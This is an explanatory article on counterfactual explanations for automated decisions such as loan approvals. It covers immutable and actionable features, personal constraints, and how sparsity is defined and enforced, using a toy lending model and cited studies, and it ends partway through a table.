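# Immutable features and sparsity in counterfactual explanations

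## What is a counterfactual explanation, and why restrict it?

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to be different about a case, usually a person, for a computer model to make a different decision. For example, if a bank's software turns down a loan application, the applicant might learn that the same application with a higher income would have been approved. This kind of explanation does not require describing the model's inner workings, which in modern machine learning can involve millions of interacting numbers, and it suggests something the applicant might do. Its usefulness depends on which changes it names, so researchers restrict it, commonly in two ways. One is to keep immutable features, those a person cannot change, such as country of birth, at their present values. The other is sparsity, which favours explanations that change only a few features.

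A model here is any procedure that takes a list of facts about a person and returns a decision. Each kind of fact, such as age, income or job, is a feature. A point consists of one value for every feature, and it can represent a real applicant or an imaginary one who differs from the real one in some respect. A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the person's own point for which the model gives the desired decision. A point is valid if the model gives it that decision.

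An invented lender looks at three features: age, from 18 to 75; income, from 0 to 100; and debt, from 0 to 50, with income and debt in thousands of euros. The lender subtracts debt from income, adds age, and approves the loan if the result is at least 60. No real lender uses such a crude rule, but anyone can check its decisions by hand. Applicant A is 30 years old, earns 30 and owes 10, which gives a score of 50, so the lender refuses the loan. Changing any one of the three features by 10 in the right direction would raise the score to exactly 60.

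| | Age | Income | Debt | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A today | 30 | 30 | 10 | 50 | refusal |
| Higher income | 30 | 40 | 10 | 60 | approval |
| No debt | 30 | 30 | 0 | 60 | approval |
| Greater age | 40 | 30 | 10 | 60 | approval |

### The nearest point with another decision

The standard version of the idea goes back to *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017). They wrote it during a legal dispute over whether the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. They thought it gives no binding right to one, but that an explanation could still help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. In their example, an applicant was refused a loan on an annual income of £30,000 and would have received it on £45,000.

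Usually a great many changes would reverse a decision. Wachter and colleagues wanted the smallest, and borrowed from philosophy the notion of the "closest possible world" in which the outcome is different. In mathematical terms, let x be the person's point, f the model and y′ the desired decision. The task is to find the point x′ that solves

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′,

where d is some measure of distance between two points. For models with a smooth numerical output, Wachter and colleagues replaced the strict condition with a penalty and minimised

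λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term grows as the model's output gets further from the target, and the second grows as x′ gets further from the person's actual data. The computer finds the best x′ for a given weight λ, raises λ, and repeats until the output is close enough to the target. This process changes the data point and keeps the model fixed, which is the reverse of training.

Which counterfactual is nearest depends on the distance function d. If distance is the sum of the changes in all features (the L1 or Manhattan distance), A's three options tie at 10, and so do mixtures such as earning 5 more and owing 5 less. Under straight-line (Euclidean) distance, the nearest valid point is one that isn't in the table, where age, income and debt each change by about 3.3, for a distance of about 5.8. Wachter and colleagues recommended the L1 distance with each feature's change divided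 by its median absolute deviation, a measure of how much people typically vary in that feature. Suppose this figure is 12 for age, 10 for income and 8 for debt among the lender's customers. Ten more years then adds 0.83 to the distance, ten more in income adds 1, and ten less in debt adds 1.25. The nearest valid point is therefore A at age 40.

"You would have got the loan if you were ten years older" is true of the model, but it is useless to A, who can do nothing to turn 40 sooner.

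Wachter and colleagues ran into the same problem in their first experiment. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance-exam score, then computed what would have to change for each of five students to get an average prediction. For both Black students in the sample, the result was a higher exam score and a change of race to "white". The researchers reasonably concluded that the network's predictions for these students depended on race. An auditor would want to know that, but the students could not act on it.

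Guidotti (2022) draws the same distinction in the review *Counterfactual explanations and how to find them*, noting that telling a loan applicant to be younger does not help the applicant but may expose a bias in the system. Whether to forbid such explanations therefore depends on their purpose. The case for forbidding them is strongest when the purpose is recourse, meaning a person's ability to get the desired decision through changes they can make.

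### "Even if", boxes and rules

A semifactual explanation describes a change to a person's features that would leave the decision the same, and it is naturally worded with "even if". For A, one would be "even if you earned 39, the lender would still refuse". In their survey *"Even if" Explanations*, Aryal and Keane (2023) count a semifactual as more convincing when it describes a larger change, which is the opposite of the preference for near counterfactuals.

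The two also affect people differently. Aryal and Keane describe a 2002 experiment by the psychologists McCloy and Byrne that used matched stories, such as one about a man who has an allergic reaction to an ice-cream sundae. Readers judged his choice to be more of a cause when they considered that he would have been fine "if only" he had avoided the sundae, and less of one when they considered that he would have reacted "even if" he had chosen the banana split. An "even if" statement about income may therefore persuade A that income hardly matters, although one more unit would have changed the decision. Researchers also disagree on a formal definition of a semifactual. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) attributes this to two conflicting aims, since a good semifactual should change the person's values a lot but change few of them.

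So far every explanation has been a single point. If A aims for an income of 40 and ends up at 43, a single point doesn't show that 43 would also work. An explanation can instead describe a whole region. The simplest kind is a box, which *Interpretable Regional Descriptors* (Dandl, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2023) defines as one interval for each numerical feature and one set of permitted categories for each categorical feature. A point lies in the box if each of its values is in the interval or set for that feature.

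Their own boxes contain semifactuals. In their example, a 22-year-old woman asks for €4,000 to buy a car, and a model rates her a moderate risk. The box around her covers ages 19 to 22, credit amounts from €4,000 to €5,389, either sex, and only rented housing. She could vary all these features at once within the box and her rating would not change. For A, a box of the same kind covers ages 18 to 30, incomes from 0 to 39 and debts from 10 to 50. Its most favourable corner (30 years old, earning 39, owing 10) scores 59, so the lender refuses everyone inside.

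A box can also contain only counterfactuals. One example is the box with age 30 to 75, income 40 to 100 and debt 0 to 10. Its least favourable corner scores 40 − 10 + 30 = 60, so the lender approves everyone inside. The box leaves out other people whom the lender would approve, such as a 30-year-old who earns 50 and owes 20. The border between approval and refusal runs diagonally through the three features, so a box with sides parallel to the feature axes cannot match it.

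A counterfactual rule is a list of conditions on features such that any point meeting them gets the desired decision. For example, the lender approves if age is at least 30, income is at least 40 and debt is at most 10. When the rule has one such condition per feature, it describes the same region as the box. Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Metarules for Local and Global Recourse*, phrase such rules to show the person which features must change and which must stay within their limits. For A, the rule would read "change income to at least 40, while keeping debt at 10 or less and age at 30 or more." The second half is easy to overlook, but A needs it because if A reached an income of 40 by borrowing another 5, the score would be 55 and the lender would refuse again.

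In practice, rules are often a little looser than this. Bewley and colleagues accept a rule if the model gives the desired output for at least a chosen share of the realistic points that satisfy it (90 per cent in their opening example), so a person can satisfy the rule and still be refused.

Regions do not solve the problem with age either. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018), which introduced an early method for producing counterfactual rules, gives the example of an applicant who is refused but would be approved at any age above 25.

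### Few changes, and possible ones

Researchers introduced both restrictions so that an applicant could use the result. *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020), a review of the early methods, gives the example of Alice, whom a bank has refused a mortgage. The explanation she gets should be sparse, meaning that it changes few features, because she will find it easier to work on one or two things than on many, and because people generally understand short explanations more easily. It should also leave immutable features alone, because she cannot, for example, become ten years younger. Sparsity caught on faster. Of the 29 methods in the review's comparison table, 18 tried to limit the number of changed features, while only ten took account of which features a person can act on. The original 2017 method is among the 18 but not the ten.

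Verma and colleagues also show where each demand enters the search problem. Immutability limits which points the search may consider, so a point with a different birthplace should be excluded however close it is. Sparsity is a penalty, added to the distance, that grows with the changes made, so a point with poor sparsity can still be chosen if it is close enough. *ACE* (2025), a more recent search method, still has this structure.

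Both restrictions are easy to confuse with proximity and sparsity, two other qualities that researchers look for. Proximity is the distance d between the explanation and the person. Sparsity, in its basic sense, is the number of features that differ, regardless of how much they differ. Guidotti gives the example of a customer who could get a loan by raising a yearly income of $12,000 to $15,000, which is one large change, or perhaps by having no other debts and owning a car, which changes two features but counts as a smaller change overall. Similarly, the nearest point to A in straight-line distance changes all three features slightly, while the sparsest points change one feature by ten.

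Plausibility is how realistic the changed person is, judged against the people in the data. The law-school experiment shows that a counterfactual can be close to the original person and still be unrealistic. When Wachter and colleagues used plain squared Euclidean distance, one grade point counted as much as one exam point, although grades span a far smaller range. The search therefore changed the grades, and it returned one student with a grade-point average of −1.6 and another with 8.4. Rescaling the distance removed those results. *Counterfactual Training* (2026), which studies how to train models so that their explanations become more plausible and actionable, notes that more plausible counterfactuals tend to require larger changes.

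*Recourse Bench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 current methods on several datasets and shows that a method can do well on one of these qualities and much worse on another. The figures below are averages for up to 50 people, each described by 20 features, whom a simple linear model had marked as likely to default on credit. CoGS, CFVAE and PROBE are later search methods. All four methods shown found a valid point for everyone in the sample.

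| Method | Features changed | Distance from the person | Distance to the five nearest real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoGS | 1.0 | 0.331 | 0.335 |
| Wachter and colleagues' method | 7.7 | 0.128 | 0.170 |
| CFVAE | 12.8 | 2.137 | 0.026 |
| PROBE | 20.0 | 0.199 | 0.235 |

CoGS changes only one feature, but by a fairly large amount. The 2017 method produces the counterfactual closest to the original person, but changes nearly eight features. CFVAE uses a neural network that has learned what the data look like, and its counterfactuals resemble real people but are very far from the original person. PROBE changes every feature a little, so an applicant would hardly know where to start.

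Ahmed and colleagues treat immutability as a condition of the test rather than something to score, so it does not appear as a column. They declare features such as age, sex or race immutable in three of their four main datasets. One of these is the credit data, where sex and age group are fixed. But the model's 20 input features appear to include those two, and PROBE changed all 20. If they do include them, some methods still change features that the benchmark declares immutable.

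## In what ways can a feature be impossible to change, and who decides?

Many mutable features can change only in certain ways. For example, a person can gain a doctorate but not lose one, and the number of credit cards they hold must be a whole number. An actionability constraint is any rule on how a person's features may change, and immutability is the simplest one.

*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) gave an early systematic treatment of immutability. It describes a change as an action a, a list of the amounts to add to the person's features x, which gives the new point x + a. The amount for feature j is a_j, which is negative if the feature falls. For applicant A, earning 10 more is the action (0, 10, 0). The search for an explanation may use only actions in A(x), the set permitted for that person. Feature j is immutable if a_j can only be 0,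 and conditionally immutable if this holds for some people and not others, as with the doctorate.

Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues later published a fuller list in *Prediction Without Preclusion* (2023). The table below follows that list but gives bounds a separate row.

| Kind of constraint | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Immutable | a_j = 0 | Number of dependants stays as it is |
| One direction only | a_j ≥ 0 | "Has applied before" can go from no (0) to yes (1), never back |
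| Bounded | lower limit ≤ x_j + a_j ≤ upper limit | Debt stays between 0 and 50 |
| Whole number | a_j is a whole number | Number of bank accounts |
| Category encoding | (x_j + a_j) + (x_k + a_k) = 1, each term 0 or 1 | j is "married", k is "single" |
| Logical implication | x_k + a_k ≤ 168 × (x_j + a_j) | j is "employed" (0 or 1), k is weekly working hours |
| Causal implication | a_j ≤ a_k | j is years of account history, k is age |

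The encoding rule is needed because many models store a category as several yes-or-no columns. Without it, a search could mark an applicant as both married and single. In the next row, 168 is the number of hours in a week, so the right-hand side limits working hours to 0 when "employed" is 0 and allows any possible number when it is 1. The first four kinds of rule each apply to a single feature, but the last three link features, so software that checks each feature separately cannot enforce those three.

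A yes-or-no feature has natural limits, but somebody has to use judgement to set the highest income that an explanation can suggest. If the limit is too low, a person may seem to have no way to get approved when one exists. If it is too high, the explanation may suggest that someone earning $50,000 increase their income to $1 million. Ustun and colleagues prefer loose limits combined with a measure of difficulty, so that an absurd change is at least rated as very difficult.

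### Features that move only through other features

*A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2020) sorts features into three groups. A bank balance is actionable, because its owner can change it directly. A birthplace is immutable. A credit score is mutable but not actionable, because nobody can set it directly, but it changes when the person does something else, such as repaying debts regularly.

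An applicant can't set a credit score directly, but it improves as they repay debt. If the search may change the score freely, the explanation may be "raise your credit score", without saying how, while holding the score fixed ignores the improvement that repayments will bring. Karimi and colleagues therefore separate actions from their downstream effects. The person changes some features, a causal model predicts how the others change as a result, and the decision model then evaluates the new set of features.

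Maragno, Röber and Birbil (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations Using Optimization With Constraint Learning*, write the response of a feature i as

new x_i = old x_i + c(new p) − c(old p),

where p stands for the features that influence i, and c describes how. Suppose A always puts a fifth of any extra income towards paying off debt, so that c is −0.2 times income. If income rises from 30 to 38.3, debt falls from 10 to 8.3, and the score reaches 60. A search that treats the two features as independent would ask for an income of 40.

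The weakness is that somebody has to supply c. Karimi and colleagues note that ordinary data on people's features are not enough to identify the causal relationships among them. When Maragno and colleagues know which features influence which, but not by how much, they train a second model to estimate the effect. Any error in that estimate carries over into the advice. The grouping can also differ from person to person. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of savings, which one person can raise by selling possessions and another only by earning more.

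Some constraints depend on a person's circumstances or on the order of the changes. In two examples from Karimi and colleagues, a person on a temporary visa cannot apply for credit, and a patient can have heart surgery only after medication has brought their blood pressure under control. A counterfactual explanation that shows only the final feature values would not show the patient that the medication must come first.

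### Age, dependants and marriage

Age doesn't fit neatly into any single row of the catalogue, because people can't choose their age but it still increases. One option, used by Maragno and colleagues, is to allow age to increase but not decrease. In their demonstration on German credit data, one explanation that satisfied the actionability constraints changed only the applicant's age. They thought it unlikely to describe a realistic person, because everything else stayed the same. Under the same rule, A would again be advised to be 40.

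Freezing age causes a different error. Kothari and colleagues give the example of an applicant whose account history has to grow by two years. If age stays fixed, the explanation describes someone who has held an account for two more years without getting older, which is impossible. The error can also make the stated change too large. Suppose A's income grows by 4 a year. With age frozen at 30, A needs an income of 40, which takes two and a half years. But after two years A will be 32 and earn 38, and 38 − 10 + 32 is already 60. If the lender counted age against applicants, the stated income could instead be too low, and A could reach it and still be refused.

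The causal rule in the table removes the impossible account holder by requiring age to rise at least as much as the account history. A search could still raise age alone, unless a further rule lets age rise only by the time the other changes take.

Ustun, Kothari and Budde and their respective colleagues all treat the number of dependants as fixed, although it can change when people have children or children leave home. Presumably they do not want a lender's software to recommend either. Ustun and colleagues explicitly list marriage among the features that "should not be considered actionable". People can marry, so this is a judgement about what a lender may properly suggest.

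Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) help to explain the unease in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*. They point out that such explanations assume a feature matters only to the decision at hand, but a marriage affects much more than a loan. Researchers differ, however, on which features they treat as open to change. For an experiment with US census data in *Towards User Guided Actionable Recourse*, Yetukuri, Hardy and Liu (2023) include marital status among the features people can act on.

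A model's designer can also make a feature immutable by how they define it. In one of the credit models that Ustun and colleagues examined, some people could do nothing to get approved because a feature recorded whether they had *ever* defaulted on a loan, which nobody can undo. The researchers suggested recording whether the person had defaulted *recently*, which changes with time.

### Limits for everyone and limits for one person

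Kothari and colleagues distinguish inherent constraints, which hold for everybody, from personalised ones, which depend on a person's circumstances. An analyst can often find inherent constraints in the description of the data. For example, nobody can work more than 168 hours a week. A personalised constraint applies to someone who cares for a sick parent and cannot take on more work. That person's income is fixed, even though most people's is not.

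Each person faces the inherent constraints plus any that come from their own circumstances. Adding constraints can only remove options, so someone who has no way to approval under the inherent constraints alone will still have none once their circumstances are considered. Someone who does have a way under the inherent constraints may still be blocked by their circumstances. Kothari and colleagues conclude that checking only the inherent constraints can show that a model is harmful but cannot certify that it is safe.

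Personal limits can be hard or soft. A hard limit rules a change out. A soft one expresses reluctance, and Yetukuri and colleagues warn against reading it as a refusal. Budde and colleagues represent hard limits by shrinking the set of permitted actions, and soft limits by giving each feature a weight in the cost:

personal cost = w_1 × cost of changing feature 1 + w_2 × cost of changing feature 2 + …

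Suppose A would much prefer earning more to clearing the debt with savings, and gives income a weight of 1 and debt a weight of 3. If the search multiplies the size of each change by its weight and picks the lowest score, earning 10 more scores 10 and clearing the debt scores 30, so the search recommends the higher income. If A can't earn more, clearing the debt is still an option, which a hard limit on changing debt would have ruled out.

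### What happens when people state their own limits

Yetukuri and colleagues let people state their preferences in three ways. A person can divide the total effort between numerical features, for example 80 per cent on the length of the loan and 20 per cent on its amount. They can also set upper and lower limits, and rank yes-or-no features such as having a guarantor. The software then changes the person's data in small random steps. A feature is more likely to change if the person gave it a high score and if the step is easy. Once the decision flips, it undoes steps that a later change, such as finding a guarantor, has made unnecessary.

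In one example, three applicants make the same loan request but have different preferences. The older method of Ustun and colleagues gives all three the same answer.

| Case | Loan duration | Loan amount | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present request | 30 months | $8,072 | no |
| Ustun and colleagues' method | 25 months | $5,669 | yes |
| Prefers a shorter loan, accepts a guarantor | 20 months | $7,372 | yes |
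| Prefers a shorter loan, no guarantor | 10 months | $6,472 | no |
| Prefers a smaller loan, accepts a guarantor | 27 months | $5,272 | yes |

The third and fourth rows show how a personal limit can put an applicant at a disadvantage. The two applicants have the same preferences about the loan, but the one without a guarantor has to repay it in half the time and borrow $900 less.

On a larger set of credit data, with a neural network making the decisions, the method found changes that would lead to approval for 94 per cent of people, and it never changed a feature that the researchers had declared off limits. The 2017 method of Wachter and colleagues succeeded for everyone but changed about 1.5 forbidden features per person, so its higher success rate is of little use to an applicant. The researchers chose the preferences in these tests themselves, so the results show that the software can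 follow instructions, but not whether real people would give useful ones.

Yetukuri and colleagues also asked 40 students and employees what they would want from a bank that refused them a loan. Sixty per cent chose to influence the bank's suggestions by scoring the possible actions, and 30 per cent wanted several sets of suggestions to choose from. These figures come from a single question about a hypothetical loan, and no respondent had to score any actions.

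Suffian, Alonso-Moral and Bogliolo (2024), in *Introducing User Feedback-based Counterfactual Explanations (UFCE)*, use simpler inputs. The user lists the features that may change and gives a range for each. To see how much the ranges matter, they simulated users at five levels of flexibility for 50 cases from a bank-loan dataset. The strictest users allowed each numerical feature to rise by up to 20 per cent of its median absolute deviation, and the most flexible by up to 100 per cent. For income, which was not measured in euros, these limits were about 10 and about 50.

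Suffian and colleagues count an explanation as feasible if it gets the desired decision, resembles real data and makes enough use of the features on the user's list. A version of the method that changes three features at once found a feasible explanation in 60 per cent of cases with the tightest ranges and 96 per cent with the loosest. The figures were 36 and 88 per cent for two features, and 16 and 38 per cent for one. Tight ranges and a demand for very few changes therefore make each other harder to satisfy, because small changes to several features can no longer add up to a large one.

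Budde and colleagues measured the drawbacks of ruling features out altogether. Their main dataset of simulated German loan applications has seven features. People in general can change four of them: income, savings, and the duration and amount of the loan. The researchers then allowed each applicant to change only three, two or one of these four, chosen at random. They compared two ways of finding recommendations. One exhaustively searches a grid of possible changes and accepts a result only if it is plausible, meaning at least as likely in the data as the applicant's present profile. The other uses a neural network trained to propose changes quickly, and its training encourages plausible results but does not guarantee them.

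| Features the applicant can change | Search: valid | Search: average cost | Network: valid | Network: plausible | Network: average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | 0.057 | 99.9% | 88.6% | 0.069 |
| 3 | 79.6% | 0.070 | 99.5% | 68.9% | 0.073 |
| 2 | 53.9% | 0.078 | 99.1% | 48.1% | 0.090 |
| 1 | 22.0% | 0.077 | 83.6% | 25.8% | 0.076 |

When only one feature can change, the search finds an acceptable recommendation for fewer than a quarter of applicants. The network's proposals still reverse most decisions, but about three-quarters of the proposed profiles are less likely than the applicant's present one. The average effort rises only a little, but this average covers only valid recommendations, so it excludes the applicants for whom the search finds nothing.

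Under soft limits, where the simulated applicants ranked the four features but ruled none out, the search succeeded as often as before. The share of applicants whose recommendation from the network involved changing their least preferred feature fell from 85 per cent to about 3 or 4 per cent, although the recommendations also became less plausible. With the exhaustive search, that share fell only from 61 per cent to between 39 and 49 per cent, depending on the penalty for changing low-ranked features. Such a recommendation is useless to anyone who really cannot change that feature, so a system that collects only rankings will appear to succeed more often than it does.

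Budde and colleagues also tested whether personal limits affect some groups more than others. Each person could change two features, mostly income and savings for a "privileged" group and mostly the amount and duration of the loan for everyone else. Women in the dataset already needed harder and less plausible changes than men, and the gap widened once personal limits applied, especially when the privileged group consisted of the highest earners. The researchers also assigned each applicant a race at random, with no effect on any other feature, and put 90 per cent of white and 5 per cent of non-white applicants in the privileged group. The results then differed by race, and non-white women fared worst. Because the researchers built the unequal limits into the data, the test cannot show how large such gaps are among real borrowers, but it does show that a fairness check can miss them if it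 assumes the same limits for everyone.

### Who should set the limits?

In most experiments, the researchers decide which features count as immutable. DFKI, a German research centre for artificial intelligence, describes the usual actionability score as the share of explanations that satisfy all the declared constraints, typically a list of immutable features or a range for each feature. Breaking an undeclared constraint therefore does not lower the score.

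In practice, the best reason to let applicants decide which features they can change is that they know things the lender does not, such as whether a relative would act as guarantor. Another reason is to limit the lender's power. An explanation that highlights some features withholds others, and Barocas and colleagues argue that this gives decision makers unchecked power. A lender that also chose which features count as changeable could steer applicants towards changes that suited its business.

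Applicants may find the task hard, though. *Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) notes that people struggle to express preferences as numbers, and proposes a graphical interface to guide them. According to Budde and colleagues' review of user studies, Koh, Kim and Jo found in 2024 that people were less frustrated when they could forbid changes or set ranges, but that assigning priorities took more mental effort. Other studies in the review found that people were more satisfied when they could state preferences, but did not consistently react better when the recommendation followed those preferences. Having a say can by itself make a procedure seem fairer, so satisfaction is weak evidence that the explanations improved.

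People can also rule out too many changes. An applicant who marks income as impossible to change, when a raise is merely unlikely, may lose the only route to approval. Budde and colleagues assume that applicants answer truthfully, since a false answer only gets them worse advice, but add that applicants could have a reason to exaggerate their limits if governments or other bodies began to help people who have no workable option.

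Defaults that applicants can adjust avoid some of these problems. In Yetukuri and colleagues' system, a domain expert sets initial values, which apply unless the applicant changes them. Suffian and colleagues similarly expect that credit managers could set realistic ranges from experience, and that applicants could set their own. This seems better for features such as income and debt, because it combines the expert's knowledge of what is common with the applicant's knowledge of what is possible. A lender could also keep marital status fixed unless an applicant asked about it. Most applicants would then not see a suggestion to marry, but someone already planning a wedding could still find out how it would affect their application.

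## What does sparsity mean, how is it enforced, and does it help people?

Once a lender and an applicant have agreed which features may change, many valid explanations usually remain. Most methods favour the ones that change few features. Counting changes is easy when the explanation is a single point, but for rules and boxes "sparse" has other meanings, which have opposite implications for features the explanation omits.

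### What happens to a feature that the explanation leaves out

In a single-point explanation, any feature not mentioned keeps its current value. So "You would get the loan if you earned 40" is true for A only while A is 30 and owes 10.

A rule is sparse if it has few conditions, and a feature without a condition may take any value. If income is the only condition, the rule has to hold even for the least favourable customer, an 18-year-old who owes 50. That customer needs an income of 92, because 92 − 50 + 18 = 60. Adding conditions on age or debt lowers the required income.

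| Conditions in the rule | Lowest income that guarantees approval |
|---|---|
| Income only | 92 |
| Income, and age at least 30 | 80 |
| Income, and debt at most 10 | 52 |
| Income, age at least 30, and debt at most 10 | 40 |

The shortest rule is the easiest to read, but A would have to more than triple an income of 30 to satisfy it.

A box is sparse if it lets few features vary and holds the others at the person's present values. When only income may vary, A's box covers incomes from 40 to 100 at age 30 and debt 10. A short message to A about either this box or the one-condition rule would mention only income, with a minimum of 40 for the box and 92 for the rule. A feature left out of the rule can take any value, but a feature left out of the box's list of variable features must stay at its present value. If A mistook the box for a rule and borrowed another 20, an income of 40 would give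 a score of only 40.

The difference is even greater for debt. The box in which only debt varies contains a single point, where A owes nothing. No valid rule has debt as its only condition, because the lender refuses an 18-year-old with no income however little they owe.

Scores for sparsity can therefore measure different things. According to DFKI, evaluations usually report the number or fraction of changed features, but for rule-based counterfactuals they may count changed rules instead. In machine learning more broadly, sparsity often describes a whole model, such as one that uses few variables. Sun, Wang and Rudin (2024) argue in *Improving Decision Sparsity* that the sparsity of the whole model matters little to someone facing a decision, because parts of the model may play no role in that person's case. From here on, sparsity again means the number of features an explanation changes.

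### Counting changes, or making them expensive

In mathematical notation, the number of changed features is

‖x′ − x‖₀ = the number of features j for which x′_j differs from x_j,

and researchers call it the L0 norm. Virgolin and Fracaros (2023), in *On the robustness of sparse counterfactual explanations to adverse perturbations*, add it to the L1 distance and minimise

‖x′ − x‖₁ + λ‖x′ − x‖₀

over the points that get the desired decision. The weight λ sets how much extra distance the search will accept to avoid changing one more feature. With λ = 3, a single change of 12 has a total cost of 15, and two changes of 5 each have a total cost of 16, so the search picks the single change although it is larger.

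The number of changed features is hard to use in the many methods that improve a point by following the slope of the objective. For A's income, the count is 1 whether A earns one more or ten more, and 0 only if income does not change. The count's slope is therefore zero almost everywhere and gives the search no direction. Sharma, Henderson and colleagues (2022) point out in *FASTER-CE* that such methods may need a smoother substitute.

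The usual substitute is the L1 distance alone. It tends to leave features unchanged because, within each feature, every further unit of change adds as much distance as the first. Suppose the search scales the lender's features by their typical variation, as before (10 for income and 8 for debt), and holds age fixed. Raising income by one unit then adds 0.1 to the distance, and cutting debt by one unit adds 0.125. Either change raises A's score by one point. Income adds less distance at every step, so the search gets all ten points from income and leaves debt unchanged. It would change debt only if income reached a limit. If A could earn at most 6 more, the search would raise income by 6 and cut debt by 4.

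Squared distance has the opposite effect. The first unit of change in a feature adds 1 to the distance, but the tenth adds 19, the difference between 10² and 9². Starting to change a new feature therefore adds less than changing the same one further, so the search spreads the change across all the features.

Both distances come from the same formula, which raises the size of each change to a power p and adds up the results. The table compares three ways for A to gain ten points under different values of p, with the features unscaled.

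| Change for A | Features changed | Total with p = 0.01 | Total with p = 1 | Total with p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income +10 | 1 | 1.02 | 10 | 100 |
| Income +5, debt −5 | 2 | 2.03 | 10 | 50 |
| Age +3.3, income +3.3, debt −3.3 | 3 | 3.04 | 10 | 33.3 |

When p is close to zero, the total is almost the same as the count. When p is 2, the order reverses.

The L1 distance does not guarantee sparsity. Keane and Smyth (2020), in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, cite tests in which many counterfactuals from the L1 method of Wachter and colleagues changed more than four features. The method also averaged more than four changed features in the benchmark by Ahmed and colleagues. One likely reason is that most models, unlike the lender's, are not linear. If each extra unit of income helps less than the one before, changing a second feature eventually becomes the better choice. Numerical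 searches also tend to stop when a change is very small but not exactly zero, and the feature still counts as changed.

In *DiCoFlex*, Furman, Marszalek and colleagues (2025) let the user choose the power p when requesting an explanation. They train a neural network on pairs, each made up of a person and one of the nearest people with the desired decision. During training, they vary the value of p used to decide who is "nearest", and the network learns how p affects the result. A user who wants fewer changes can then choose a small p without retraining the network. They call this a soft constraint because it encourages small changes to only some of the features but does not freeze the rest. It works mainly on numerical features.

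Learning from real people has a drawback, because two people rarely differ in only one or two respects. Keane and Smyth compared cases with different outcomes in 20 standard datasets. In nearly every dataset, fewer than 1 per cent of the pairs differed in only one or two features. In German credit data with 20 features, 99.9 per cent of about 177,000 pairs differed in at least five. Treating values within 1 per cent of each other as equal helped only a little. A network trained on such pairs therefore gets few examples of very sparse changes.

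A hard cap is stricter than any penalty. The search accepts only points with ‖x′ − x‖₀ ≤ k, however much closer another point may be. Optimisation software can impose the cap by giving each feature j a switch u_j, which is either 0 or 1, and requiring

|a_j| ≤ M_j × u_j for every feature, and u_1 + u_2 + … ≤ k,

where a_j is the change in feature j and M_j is the largest change allowed. If a switch is 0, its feature cannot move, and at most k switches can be 1. The cap may of course rule out every valid point.

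Another approach is to search first and undo changes afterwards. Sharma and colleagues compress people's data into a shorter list of numbers and search there for a direction that changes one chosen feature. Converting the result back may still shift other features, so the software resets them and checks the decision again. If the result is still a refusal, the software varies the chosen feature at random until it finds an approval or stops without one. For example, if a search changed all three of A's features by 3.3, resetting age and debt would leave an income of 33.3 and a score of 53.3, so the income would still have to rise to 40. Sharma and colleagues warn that this step takes time and may make the result less realistic.

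The order in which software undoes changes can also determine the advice. Suppose a search proposes that A earn 41 and owe nothing, which gives a score of 71. Without the repayment the score would be 61, and without the raise it would be 60, so the software could undo either change but not both. It would advise A to earn more or to repay the debt, depending on which change it tested first.

### How hard is it to find the fewest changes?

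For a linear model like the lender's, finding the fewest changes is easy if the features can change independently. The software calculates the most that each feature could add to the score, then adds these amounts from largest to smallest until the total is large enough. If A can earn up to 6 more and clear a debt of 10, clearing the debt alone provides the ten missing points. If A needed 15 points, both changes would be necessary, and together they would provide 16.

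Decision trees, which reach a decision through a series of questions about features, also allow a fast search. At each question, Sun and colleagues store the routes from there to every favourable outcome. The software then goes back up through the questions that led to a person's refusal and looks for the route that changes the fewest answers, skipping any question the person already answers in the right way. They also prove that one change is enough whenever changing the answer to any single question on the person's path would lead straight to a favourable outcome.

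A model with d features has 2^d possible sets of features to change, which is more than a million for 20 features. For some models, there is no obvious shortcut to searching these sets. Suppose a model approves an applicant only if at least one feature changes in each of several overlapping lists, such as "guarantor or savings" and "savings or job". Finding the fewest changes then means finding the smallest set of features that includes something from every list. This is the hitting set problem, which is NP-hard, so no one knows a method that is fast on every large case, and most experts doubt that one exists. A small neural network can represent such a model with one unit for each list and a final unit that checks whether all of them are active.

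In 2020, Barceló and colleagues studied models with yes-or-no features and proved that deciding whether k changes can reverse a decision is NP-complete for multilayer neural networks but takes polynomial time for linear models and decision trees. These results describe the worst case. If an explanation may change at most two of 20 features, the software has only 210 sets of features to check, though it still has to find suitable values within each.

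### What fewer changes cost

An explanation that changes fewer features often has to change each one by more. Sun and colleagues study this with a measure called the sparse explanation value. They compare the person with a reference, a typical case that got the other decision, and count how many of the person's features must take the reference's values before the decision changes. In their example, an applicant rents, has a high-school education and wants to borrow more than $10,000, and a model rates the applicant as high risk. Changing "rents" to "owns" is enough for a low-risk rating, so the value is 1.

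The number and size of the changes depend on the reference. Suppose the lender compares A with a 45-year-old who earns 55 and owes 12. Giving A that income is enough on its own, since it raises the score to 75, but it raises A's income by 25 when 10 would be enough. A closer reference might be a 36-year-old who earns 36 and owes 8. Copying just one of this person's values doesn't get A approved, but copying both age and income does, by raising the score to 62. The closer reference therefore gives two changes that total 12, instead of one change of 25.

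Sun and colleagues give the example of a 21-year-old who would get a loan if their credit history were 15 years long instead of three. Only one feature changes, but the applicant would have had to start borrowing at age six. To find more believable references, they suggest three methods, which work by grouping the approved people and using the centre of the nearest group, by adjusting the reference slightly, or, for decision trees, by using the favourable outcomes within the tree. The next table shows the results for one person in a credit dataset.

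| | External risk score | Satisfactory accounts | Card balance, % of limit | Accounts never late, % | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 69 | 10 | 117 | 90 | |
| Average reference | 72.65 | 21.47 | 22.39 | 90 | 3 |
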